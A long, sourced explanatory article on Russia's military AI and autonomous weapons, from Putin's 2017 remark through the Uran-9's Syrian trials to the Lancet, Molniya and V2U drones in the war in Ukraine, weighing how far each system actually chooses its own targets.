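# Russian military AI and autonomous weapons, from Putin's 2017 remark to the war in Ukraine

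## What did Putin say about AI in 2017, and what did Russia do next?

Russia is one of the main military powers developing unmanned weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) for war. Its forces tried a robotic combat vehicle, the Uran-9, in Syria, and they have flown attack drones with some automated functions against Ukraine. At the United Nations talks in Geneva, its diplomats have opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person activates them. Before most of this, on 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin made the best-known Russian statement on AI when he told schoolchildren that whoever leads in it will rule the world.

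### The open lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin spoke on the Day of Knowledge, when the Russian school year starts, at a nationwide "open lesson" about science and careers in the Yaroslavl region, northeast of Moscow. Pupils and teachers from 16,000 schools took part and the total audience passed one million, according to *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, an article by the state-funded broadcaster RT. In 45 minutes, Putin covered space, medicine and the human brain as well as AI.

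Most later writers quote RT's English wording. Putin said that AI is the future "not only for Russia, but for all humankind", and that it brings huge opportunities along with threats that are hard to predict. In the sentence that became famous, he said that whoever takes the lead in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he would not like to see anyone monopolise the field, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the entire world, as it does with nuclear technology.

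The sentence is missing from the Kremlin's English transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), which covers only the opening remarks. English readers therefore depend on press translations, which differ slightly in wording but not in meaning. In RT's version, Putin objects to anyone who would "monopolize" AI, while in the version from the American news site GantNews, he warns against a monopoly in any one "pair of hands". *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) cites a same-day report from the business outlet RBC for the Russian original, and Nadibaidze's translation matches RT's.

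In his opening remarks, Putin told the pupils that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He specified that he meant competitors, not enemies.

Putin also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost to the other side's would have "no other choice but to surrender", according to *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler …'* (Associated Press, 2017). RT left this prediction out. The AP report does not specify whether software or people would control the drones. Quartz's *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence* described them as "ostensibly controlled by artificial intelligence", but that description is Quartz's own interpretation.

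### Did he announce an arms race?

Much of the foreign press took Putin's remark as a sign of an AI arms race. The headline of WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) is typical, and the article opened by describing his lesson as "tips on planetary domination". Three days after the lesson, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, as IBTimes UK reported in *'The cause of World War 3'*. The remark also entered the academic literature quickly. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), published in *Texas National Security Review*, opens by crediting Putin with moving AI from the laboratories to the forefront of international politics.

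Some writers immediately objected to alarmist readings of the remark. Meyer (2017) wrote in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that some "more excitable outlets" had reported a Russian plan to take over the world with AI, which was not quite what Putin had said. Meyer pointed to Putin's warning about monopoly and compared it to a worry of Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the first developer of a very advanced system might leave everyone else behind. The military news site TWZ also noted, in *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, that Putin had not been speaking specifically about military AI. A later blog post from the London School of Economics gave the mildest reading, that the new "rulers" might be business and social leaders.

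That last reading is hard to reconcile with the prediction about drones, or with Putin's later remarks. In May 2019 he told a meeting on AI that anyone who could secure a monopoly in the field would rule the world. TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* reports that in the same speech he listed the "security and defense capability of the state" among the things that depend on Russia's technological sovereignty in AI.

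The context supports reading Putin's remark as being about rivalry between states, including military rivalry, but not as announcing a weapons programme or a race he expected Russia to win. In 2018 the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, took the remark as a recognition of where Russia stood in the technology race and of the need to find resources for it. This seems the best interpretation, because a country that trails has good reason to warn against monopolies and gives up nothing by promising to share a lead it does not have. Putin made the complaint more pointed in November 2023, when he said that the West must not gain a monopoly in AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, as reported in GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*.

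Nadibaidze also doubts that a race is enough to explain Russia's interest in military AI. She gives several domestic motives, none of which depends on Putin's remark. Russia has a very long border to patrol, falling numbers of military personnel, and a smaller defence budget than the United States or China. Status is another motive, since Russian leaders present AI as a great-power achievement that succeeds space flight and nuclear weapons.

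### Degrees of autonomy

Whether Russia has built "AI weapons" depends heavily on what the phrase covers. For example, a small drone with a camera and a warhead might attack an enemy truck on a road.

In the simplest case, called remote operation, a person watches the video and steers the drone into the truck over a radio or cable link. The radio link is the weak point because the enemy can jam it, and the drone then stops responding to its operator.

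Software can give a drone a function called lock-on. A person still chooses the target, such as a truck, by marking it on the screen. The software then follows the target and steers the drone through its last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the link.

Suppose instead the person sends the drone to an area and does nothing more. The software searches the camera's images for objects that look like military vehicles (automatic target recognition), selects the truck and attacks it. Only this drone is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, which Nadibaidze takes from the legal scholar Christof Heyns. It covers robotic weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. States dispute the exact wording.

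The difference can be invisible from outside, because the same aircraft may have more than one mode. Nadibaidze gives the example of the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition (a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target). A report to the UN Security Council in March 2021 suggested that the Kargu-2 had been set to attack autonomously in Libya, and media around the world called it the first "killer robot". It remains unclear whether it was operating autonomously there.

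AI and autonomy are different. An automated system follows a fixed script, an autonomous one performs a task without detailed rules for each step, and AI is a family of techniques that either can use. A remotely steered drone, for example, might use AI only to sharpen its picture. Russian military writers use "automation", "robotisation" and "intellectualisation" for overlapping ideas, so a Russian claim about robots may not be about AI. As of early 2022, before the newer attack drones appeared in Ukraine, Nadibaidze judged Russia better at automation and remote control than at machine learning, and the unmanned vehicles it had in service were still remotely operated.

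### Plans and institutions

Russia's interest in military robots, and its programme to develop them, predate Putin's 2017 remark. Nadibaidze traces the interest to the remotely controlled tanks that the Red Army tested before and during the Second World War. In 2012 the government created the Advanced Research Foundation, a counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Defence Ministry opened a robotics research centre. In 2014 the ministry adopted a concept for military robots up to 2030 and a development programme with an ambitious target of making 30 per cent of combat power robotic, or partly or fully autonomous, by 2025.

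After 2017, Russia paid more attention to AI itself. In his annual address to parliament in March 2018, Putin said that those who missed the technological wave would "be submerged and drown", and he called for the removal of all barriers to robots, AI and unmanned vehicles (The Wilson Quarterly, 2018). That month the Defence Ministry, the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences held a conference on AI, after which officials released a ten-point plan.

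The full list appears in Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*. Most of it concerns organisation and people:

- a consortium for AI and big data, and a fund to provide expertise on automated systems
- a state system for training AI specialists
- an AI laboratory at Era, the ministry's new research campus at Anapa on the Black Sea
- a national AI centre, and a system for checking whether AI products meet given requirements
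- research to monitor AI development abroad
- war games to find out how AI changes military operations
- discussion of the proposals at that summer's military forums, and an annual AI conference

The plan does not mention any particular weapon. Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, thought the ministry had concluded it could not outspend its competitors and might "out-organize" them instead. He also cautioned that the plan was not yet an official roadmap and lacked concrete proposals for involving private companies. Parts of the plan were carried out. Era opened in 2018 and, according to Nadibaidze, has an AI laboratory. But people from civilian institutes and companies wrote a later roadmap for digital technologies, and the American Foreign Policy Council noticed that it did not publicly name the Defence Ministry.

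Putin approved the national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), available in English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers research, data, hardware, education and regulation, but contains nothing on weapons or the armed forces. Its general goals include national security, the well-being of the population and a competitive economy. One of its principles forbids using AI to harm people intentionally. Taken literally, that would exclude most weapons, so the strategy is evidently a plan for the civilian economy. The lack of military content reveals little about the military's intentions, since the defence ministry had been writing separate programmes for robots since 2014.

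The ministry was slower to set up a department for AI. In May 2021 Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, told a conference that the ministry would create one, with a separate budget, by 1 December, the state news agency TASS reported. Practical application was "something that is missing today", he said. The department's existence was announced on 17 August 2022, more than eight months after the deadline and nearly six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022) gives the department's purpose as intensifying work on AI for new weapons and military equipment, and CNA's *ARMY 2022 Recap* (2022) lists it among the main developments at that year's arms exhibition.

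Also in 2022, the military adopted a "Concept" for developing and using weapons with AI, the document most directly relevant to autonomous weapons. Russia cited it in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General as evidence that its forces take the law of war seriously, but did not attach or summarise it.

It does set out Russia's official view of human control. An operator "or the upper-level control system" must be able to intervene, change a weapon's mode of operation or switch it off. Beyond that, each state should choose its own forms of control, which need not be direct. These could include limits on the types of target, the area or the duration of an attack, as well as testing and reliable engineering. On this view, a drone that chooses which truck to attack could still be under human control, provided that someone had confined it to military vehicles in a certain area for a certain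 time and could call it off. Russia repeated in a 2026 working paper for the UN that control is "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control".

Officials have sounded stricter at home than at the UN. Alexander Osadchuk, the head of the ministry's innovation directorate, said in an August 2023 television interview, carried by TASS, that AI would never have the right to use weapons, though it could identify objects and advise on decisions. That would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, while Russia's position at the UN would not. *Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) also described a human in the loop as the ministry's guiding approach. The two positions are compatible only if Osadchuk was describing current policy and the diplomats were protecting the freedom to change it.

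Russia has since given AI a larger place in its military planning. In December 2025 Defence Minister Andrey Belousov called for "particular attention" to AI in the forces, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). Later that month the Kremlin announced that the state armaments programme for 2027–2036 would use AI widely. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* lists nuclear forces, air defence and unmanned systems among the priorities.

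### Money, researchers and chips

No reliable public total exists for Russian spending on military AI, and Nadibaidze warns that media reports and manufacturers' statements are a poor basis for estimating it. Two figures from 2019 are for proposed spending on AI in general. Deputy Prime Minister Maksim Akimov said in May that a federal AI project might receive about $1.3 billion over six years if the government approved it, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) put the possible investment at up to $1.4 billion. The Advanced Research Foundation, which does work on weapons, had an estimated budget of $63 million for 2021, but that covered all of its projects, including hypersonic vehicles.

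Even the hopeful numbers are small by international standards. The American Foreign Policy Council cited an expectation that private AI investment in Russia would reach 28 billion roubles, or $500 million, by 2020. The Russian strategy put worldwide investment at about $40 billion by 2017. The years and definitions do not match exactly, but Russia's share would be on the order of one per cent.

The evidence on Russia's AI talent is more mixed. The strategy cited strong schools of mathematics and physics and regular victories in international student Olympiads. It also set a target of ending the shortage of AI specialists by 2030, partly by recruiting from abroad. Defense One mentioned the emigration of talented software developers as a concern, and Quartz wrote in 2017 that Russia had little presence in mainstream AI research.

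Chips look like the harder constraint. The strategy called for Russian microprocessors that would match the world's best in speed and energy efficiency by 2024, which suggests that Russia did not have them. Western sanctions on high technology added to the problem after the invasion of 2022, and in 2023 Bendett described the government and the ministry as still looking for ways to adapt. In late 2025 Putin was presenting nuclear power as the way to expand the country's computing capacity for AI, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. Russia is strong in electricity, but that does not make up for a lack of advanced processors.

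The spending figures all date from before the full-scale war, so they show that Russia started far behind the United States and China, but not how large the gap is today. They also cover AI in general, and a military can do a lot with less spending. For example, steering a drone into a truck that a person has already marked takes far less computing than training a leading AI model.

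## What went wrong with the Uran-9 in Syria?

The Uran-9 is a small tank with no crew inside. It weighs about 12 tonnes and is five metres long, just over half the length of Russia's T-90 tank. Its turret carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles with a range of about 6 km, and rockets for use against dug-in infantry. The armour stops shell splinters and rifle bullets but perhaps not heavy machine-gun fire, according to *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* (The National Interest, January 2019). A commander and an operator control the vehicle by radio from an armoured truck, at a claimed distance of about 3 km.

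The Uran-9 was a remotely operated weapon with some automated driving, not an autonomous one. Army Guide, an online catalogue of military equipment, lists one automatic mode, for driving in a column. If the signal dropped, the vehicle also had some ability to steer around obstacles on a pre-programmed path. The National Interest mentions claims that it could find and attack targets by itself, but does not identify who made them. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, cites two Russian military authors who wrote in 2019 that only a human, working by remote control, could decide to open fire.

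### Anisimov's findings

Almost everything known about the Uran-9's performance in Syria comes from A. P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, who presented a paper at a conference in St Petersburg's naval academy on 3–6 April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* brought it to English readers, and Bendett's *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018) gave a fuller account. Anisimov worked for the customer rather than the manufacturer, so he had little reason to hide faults.

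The most damaging problem was the short range of the radio link. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the vehicle from an average of only 300 to 500 metres, between a tenth and a sixth of the claimed distance. Walls and hills weaken radio signals, and a ground vehicle, unlike a high-flying drone, usually has some between it and its operator. The control truck had to follow the robot to within range of enemy machine guns, which defeated much of the purpose of removing the crew from the tank.

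Operators also lost control of the vehicle completely, which Anisimov counted 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Even during a short loss, they could not aim the gun or order a retreat, and a long one gave an enemy time to destroy the vehicle or haul it away. The English accounts of his paper do not give the total operating time needed to calculate a failure rate.

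The running gear was also unreliable. The suspension springs and the rollers that support and guide the tracks had problems, and the vehicle needed frequent repairs in the field. These repairs limited how long it could stay in action and required mechanics to work close to the fighting.

The cannon fired late six times and failed once. A delay of a few seconds matters little when the target is a building, but a man crossing a street will have moved on before the shot. Anisimov also recorded eight faults in the firing circuits of the anti-tank missiles.

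The sensors could find and identify targets at no more than 2 km, although the official claim was about 6 km by day and 3 km at night. The crew therefore could not use most of the missiles' range unless someone else found the targets, and an enemy with better sights could shoot first. Another optical device, meant to detect enemy sights, missed them and produced false signals. The operators had low-resolution monochrome screens.

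Finally, the vehicle had to stop before it could fire. For decades, tanks have had stabilisers, which keep the gun and sight on a target while the hull pitches over rough ground. The Uran-9 had none, so it could not give covering fire while advancing with infantry, and each halt made it an easier target. Bendett noticed that in a publicly released test video the vehicle fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary. The video also showed a large open field, where few buildings would have interfered with the radio link.

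### Which range figure is right?

Published figures for the control range in Syria differ by a factor of ten. The best-supported figure is 300 to 500 metres, which Defence Blog and Bendett both took from Anisimov's paper. The National Interest also cites Anisimov but gives 300 to 400 metres, probably by mistake.

Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) is the outlier, giving 33 to 54 metres around "high-rise" buildings. It looks like a garbled copy of Business Insider India's *Russia's Uran-9 robot tank reportedly performed horribly in Syria* (2018), which had converted Defence Blog's figures to 984 to 1,640 feet and changed the low-rise buildings to high-rise ones. Those distances are 328 to 547 yards, and a misplaced decimal point gives almost exactly Army Recognition's numbers. Army Recognition also put the claimed range at 2.9 km,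 which is Business Insider India's 1.8 miles converted back into kilometres.

Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) attributes similar criticisms to a report by the British arms company BAE Systems, but much of the quoted wording had appeared in The National Interest's article five months earlier. This supposed second assessment therefore adds no further evidence. The case against the Uran-9 rests on Anisimov's paper, which other articles repeat.

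### Did it really fight?

Anisimov concluded that Russia's combat ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years before they could carry out the usual tasks of battle. In the meantime, he suggested using them for one-off missions against fixed and fortified positions, with repair crews nearby. He said they should always accompany other forces, because a breakdown could otherwise ruin the mission.

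An industry source gave a very different account, telling the defence publisher Jane's in September 2018 that the vehicle had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment". Keller (2019) rejected this claim outright in *Russia's Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway*. Jane's also reported that the manufacturer, Kalashnikov, was working on the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth. It is hard to see why Kalashnikov would have prioritised these if the control link had performed well in Syria.

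Some observers doubted that the Uran-9 had been in Syria at all. Deputy Defence Minister Yuri Borisov said in May 2018 that it had proved itself there, around the time it appeared in the Victory Day parade in Moscow. Hollings pointed out in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria* that Russia had shown no footage, although it wanted export customers and had readily publicised its mine-clearing robot, the Uran-6. One blurry picture probably showed a Syrian T-55 tank. Bendett also found the lack of publicity odd, but thought the tests might have been secret.

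In early 2016, Russian media reported that ten combat robots had helped Syrian troops kill about 70 rebels without losing a soldier. Bellingcat's *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016) questioned that report.

The Uran-9 probably was deployed to Syria, since a ministry inventing a deployment would be unlikely to include the 19 losses of control reported in Anisimov's paper. Whether it fought there is less certain. Defence Blog, describing the paper, wrote of "combat missions", while in 2021 the London think tank Chatham House described the trials as taking place in a "near-combat setting". Neither named a battle or an enemy target that the vehicle destroyed.

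The date is also unclear. Army Recognition gives May 2017, but Business Insider India wrote only "in May" in a July 2018 article, which implies May 2018. It probably confused the date with the month of Borisov's announcement, because Anisimov had already presented his results in April.

### Adoption and disappearance

In January 2019 Kalashnikov's general director, Vladimir Dmitriev, announced that the army had adopted the Uran-9. The announcement seems to have overstated the vehicle's progress. In October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, the head of the Ground Forces, said they would accept it into service in 2022 and hold large-scale tests that year to decide how many to buy, as Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Jane's.

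The fleet was small. The National Interest reported a purchase of 22 vehicles in 2016. MilitaryLeak's *russian armed forces to receive 20 uran 9 unmanned combat ground vehicle* (2021) describes a delivery of five sets of four vehicles, plus two more. These also total 22 and may be the same batch. Another batch was then ready. Chatham House reported a plan for a unit of 20 vehicles that would spend several years studying how to use the Uran-9 in combat.

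In the Vostok exercise of 2018, the Uran-9 covered mine-clearing robots and engineers. In Zapad-2021, it reportedly destroyed targets 3 to 5 km away, although in Syria its sensors could not identify anything beyond 2 km. The upgrades may have worked, or someone else may have located the targets, but Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, calls the 2021 drill scripted, so it is poor evidence for either explanation.

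Russia's arms-export agency reported foreign requests for the Uran-9 in 2019, and Myanmar's military leaders attended demonstrations, but Kohanets, in *From Hype to Humiliation*, found no public export contract.

There is also no good evidence that Russia has used the vehicle in Ukraine. Bendett found no deployment or test there as of May 2024, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) says the Uran-9 has disappeared from view. A recent article by Khomenko, *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots*, does list the Uran-9 among systems now in use at the front, citing a study by the Kyiv think tank StateWatch. This appears to be a misreading. According to Levytska's summary of the study, *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems in war* (2026), StateWatch contrasts the "largely demonstrative" Uran-9 with the robots that Russia now uses.

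The faults found in Syria may be only part of the reason for its absence. Bendett argues that Russia tested its pre-war robots mostly where nothing threatened to destroy them, and had no clear plan for accepting their loss. In Ukraine, small drones find and attack almost any vehicle within 10 to 15 km of the front line, and a large, expensive robot is an easy target. In 2021, a Russian analyst predicted that artillery would "annihilate" vehicles like the Uran-9 in a major battle.

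Russia's more successful ground robots have been simpler. The Uran-6 cleared mines in Syria, which did not require finding and shooting a moving enemy, and in Ukraine it has worked only in areas already cleared of threats. The Kuryer, a small tracked vehicle that volunteers began building for the war, had a basic price of about $11,000 in 2024. It can carry supplies, a machine gun or a grenade launcher. In March 2024, drones destroyed several Kuryers that attacked Ukrainian trenches. By 2026 the Kuryer was the most widely deployed Russian ground robot, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet*.

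The period covered by Anisimov's forecast ends between 2028 and 2033. The forecast already looks too pessimistic for ground robots in general, since RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes an operation in which such robots took a position from Russian forces. It has so far been more accurate for Russia. A Ukrainian commander told Ukrainska Pravda that Russia's use of ground robots still seemed experimental, and internal Russian documents suggested that a ground robot covered an average of only 3 km a week, mostly behind the front.

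### The radio link and the case for autonomy

The Syrian trials are weak evidence about Russian AI. The faults Anisimov reported were in the radio link, the running gear (including the suspension springs), the weapons and the optics. The operator chose the targets, so the trials did not test how well software could choose them.

The trials help explain why Russian designers wanted machines that depend less on a radio link to an operator. In *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) describe three ways around the problem. A cable avoids radio but can get tangled, and a drone can relay the signal from above the buildings if it can fly there safely. The third way is to give the vehicle enough AI to operate without a person, but they thought Russia was unlikely to manage this soon. Anisimov's proposals included more secure communications, and navigation that could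 work without satellite signals.

More autonomy would not have made the Uran-9 effective, though. An autonomous version would have had the same problems with its springs and cannon, and its sensors still would not have identified anything beyond 2 km. Its software would also have had to tell friend from enemy, which Anisimov listed among the unsolved problems of ground robots worldwide.

Russia's Advanced Research Foundation built Marker, a vehicle for testing machine vision and autonomous movement, and released video of it in 2019. State media announced a trial in eastern Ukraine in early 2023, but Bendett could find no published results. In May 2021, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had announced mass production of robots that could fight autonomously. Chatham House noted that he did not specify which robots he meant, which left experts guessing. Five years later, StateWatch found that people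 still remotely controlled every Russian ground robot at the front.

The link to the operator is still the robots' main weakness. Most Russian units lost access to the Starlink satellite network in February 2026 and had to go back to radio, which terrain and jamming disrupt. Ukrainska Pravda reports that they now use signal repeaters and fibre-optic cable, and send small drones to escort the robots. In a few cases an operator has climbed aboard and driven the robot, which solves the communication problem but puts a soldier back in danger.

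## How autonomous are the Lancet and Russia's newer attack drones?

The Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition, is mostly operated remotely, but its software can take over in the last seconds of an attack. The evidence that Russia has used autonomous weapons concerns two later, cheaper drones, the V2U and a version of the Molniya. Most of that evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and technicians who examined wreckage.

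### How a Lancet attack works

ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of Kalashnikov, developed the Lancet in 2019, and Russian forces have used it heavily in Ukraine since autumn 2022, according to Kyiv Post. The larger version carries a 3 kg warhead and can fly for about 40 minutes. Faragasso writes in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* that a crew of two launches the drone from a catapult.

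A Lancet attack usually begins with a reconnaissance drone, often an Orlan-10, sending video to a ground station. The crew there picks out a target, such as a howitzer, and the station sends the Lancet the target's coordinates and pictures of it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this sequence in its 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

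The operator watches through a camera in the Lancet's nose and steers it by radio. An Orlan-10 overhead can relay the signal to extend the range. In the final dive, at up to 300 km/h, the operator may hand over to software. One Lancet operator told an interviewer that he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. The feature he described is lock-on, because he had already chosen the target. CSIS connects Ira with IRRA, image-analysis software used on ZALA Aero's civilian drones to find fires and faults in energy facilities. That connection is plausible but unproven, since it rests largely on the similar names.

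Jamming is the main reason to put such software on board. By late 2023, improved Ukrainian jammers were disabling Lancets by cutting the control signal, according to Kyiv Post. As a drone dives, it is close to any jammer protecting the target, and hills and buildings begin to block its signal, much as they did with the Uran-9 in Syria. Lock-on helps only during the dive, so if jamming covers the whole approach, the drone must also navigate and find its target on its own.

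A simpler solution is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. Russian forces used such drones in growing numbers from mid-2024, while both armies were having trouble with machine vision, software that recognises things in camera images. However, the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance.

### How often does it hit?

Russian forces reportedly launched about 400 Lancets in September 2025 and about 2,200 Molniya-2s, a much cheaper drone. Both figures come from CSIS, and neither shows how many drones reached a target.

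Published strike videos are not a reliable guide to the Lancet's hit rate. Russian units choose which videos to release and have little reason to show a Lancet that lost its signal or dived into a field, so counting videos overstates the share of attacks that succeed. Some successful strikes are also left out, because a hit that no other drone filmed may leave no public record.

A Lancet may explode on film without destroying its target. A video from September 2023 showed one detonating beside a Ukrainian MiG-29 fighter near Kryvyi Rih, but the aircraft seemed to have only minor damage. Nets and metal fencing stopped other Lancets before they reached the vehicle underneath. Faragasso calls the Lancet effective against Western-supplied armour and artillery. The videos show that it can destroy such targets, but they don't show how many attempts that takes.

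### Does the Lancet choose its own targets?

ZALA Aero has claimed that the Lancet can choose its own targets. In the company's account, which Kyiv Post reported in late 2023, the operator loads data about an area before launch. The Lancet then flies there, scans the ground and picks the most important target without a radio link, preferring, say, an air-defence system to an artillery piece. A drone that worked this way would be an autonomous weapon, but a manufacturer's claim is weak evidence, as the Uran-9's claimed control range showed.

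A Lancet that Ukrainians had taken apart by March 2023 seemed to support the company's account. It contained a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for running AI programs on robots and cameras. Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, wrote that it allowed the drone to "autonomously seek and track specific objects". Later in the same report, he described a more modest use, in which the computer helps identify possible targets and passes the information to a ground operator.

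The same Jetson computer could sharpen the video, navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, follow a truck that the operator has marked, or select the truck on its own. Its software determines which of these it does, and a photograph of the circuit board does not show the software. The Albatross M5, a Russian reconnaissance drone, also uses a Jetson. CSIS also warns that such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. Better evidence would be code recovered from the computer, or the absence of any radio through which an operator could intervene.

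Videos of failed attacks are evidence that the Lancet's lock-on was unreliable in early 2024, but not that the drone had been selecting its own targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage published in late January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone*, which summarises a Forbes article, mentions other attacks that missed or hit the wrong thing, and treats them as a setback for a potentially "truly autonomous" weapon. But swerving from a vehicle to debris is a failure to follow a target, which can happen whether the operator or the drone chose it.

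Even lock-on may play a smaller part than ZALA Aero suggests. The company has credited Lancets with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that, judging by the flight path in footage of one such strike, a person seemed to have steered the Lancet all the way to its target.

In the most direct statement on the question, Ukraine's military intelligence said in March 2026 that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is "attempting to implement elements of autonomous targeting" with computers such as the Jetson, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions*. The claim that a person still steers the drone is more credible because the agency published its findings to strengthen the case for sanctions, which gave it a reason to emphasize the drone's AI. This may soon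 change, since the agency had just identified a Lancet shot down over Kyiv, far from its usual targets near the front, and suspected an upgrade.

The presence of an operator does not show how much that person decides. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions from around the world. Manufacturers advertised most of them as needing a person to authorise each strike, and Bode and Watts found references to AI only for the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They warned that sensor-based targeting could still make human control "more nominal than meaningful", and that public sources contain too little information to judge the quality of that control.

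### Cheap drones with machine vision

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used AI drones at scale. Most of the drones described that way used narrow machine vision to lock on to a target that an operator still had to pick. The Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone that entered serial production that May, worked this way. After almost two years of tests, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". The cameras on its small attack drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, and the software struggled to follow moving targets.

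Lock-on has since become common, largely because of the Molniya. Volunteers first built this small fixed-wing drone in garages from foam and plywood, and it reached the front by May 2024. The state then paid for mass production. The basic model cost about $300 at first, and a version with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000. Estimates of a Lancet's cost range from $30,000 to $50,000.

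All the Molniya models now in mass production have basic machine vision, according to CSIS. The Molniya shows how quickly simple AI can spread through an army once it is cheap. Its lock-on software follows a moving patch that stands out from the background, but can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. In the standard version, a person chooses the target.

### The V2U

The V2U is a stronger candidate for an autonomous weapon. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has a range of about 40 to 60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine. It has a newer Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used program for detecting objects in images.

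The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, through which an operator could have sent commands. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS concludes from the lack of a link, the onboard computer and the drone's behaviour that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. The lack of a link is the strongest evidence, because it means nobody could have chosen a target once the drone was in the air, although the drone could still have flown to a point programmed before launch.

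The drones' behaviour is weaker evidence of autonomy. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones selected targets and made decisions as a group. But the incident predates the earliest versions known to lack a modem, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

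The Institute for the Study of War generally found that AI drones were not yet in use at scale, but it described what appears to be the same drone as an early exception. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six, and the drones did not need an operator to approve the final strike. At that rate they would have launched 900 to 1,500 a month, at least twice the number of Lancets reported for September. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's general finding, unless the launch figure was too high or operators were still directing many of the flights.

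Ukrainian investigators have also found Jetson computers in Shahed-type drones, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia calls the Geran-2. These drones can fly without radio contact to coordinates that people enter before launch, in which case the drone does not choose the target. A camera and a Jetson could help a drone navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals, or find a particular object on arrival. The published evidence for the Shahed types is mainly the hardware, and it is not possible to tell from that alone which of these the computer was doing.

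### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July 2026 that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Conventional drone detectors might give no early warning of it. Three days later, one of a group of about six drones crashed into a wall near a petrol station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

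The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, cites Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic examiners as saying that people programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. Software was then meant to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet.

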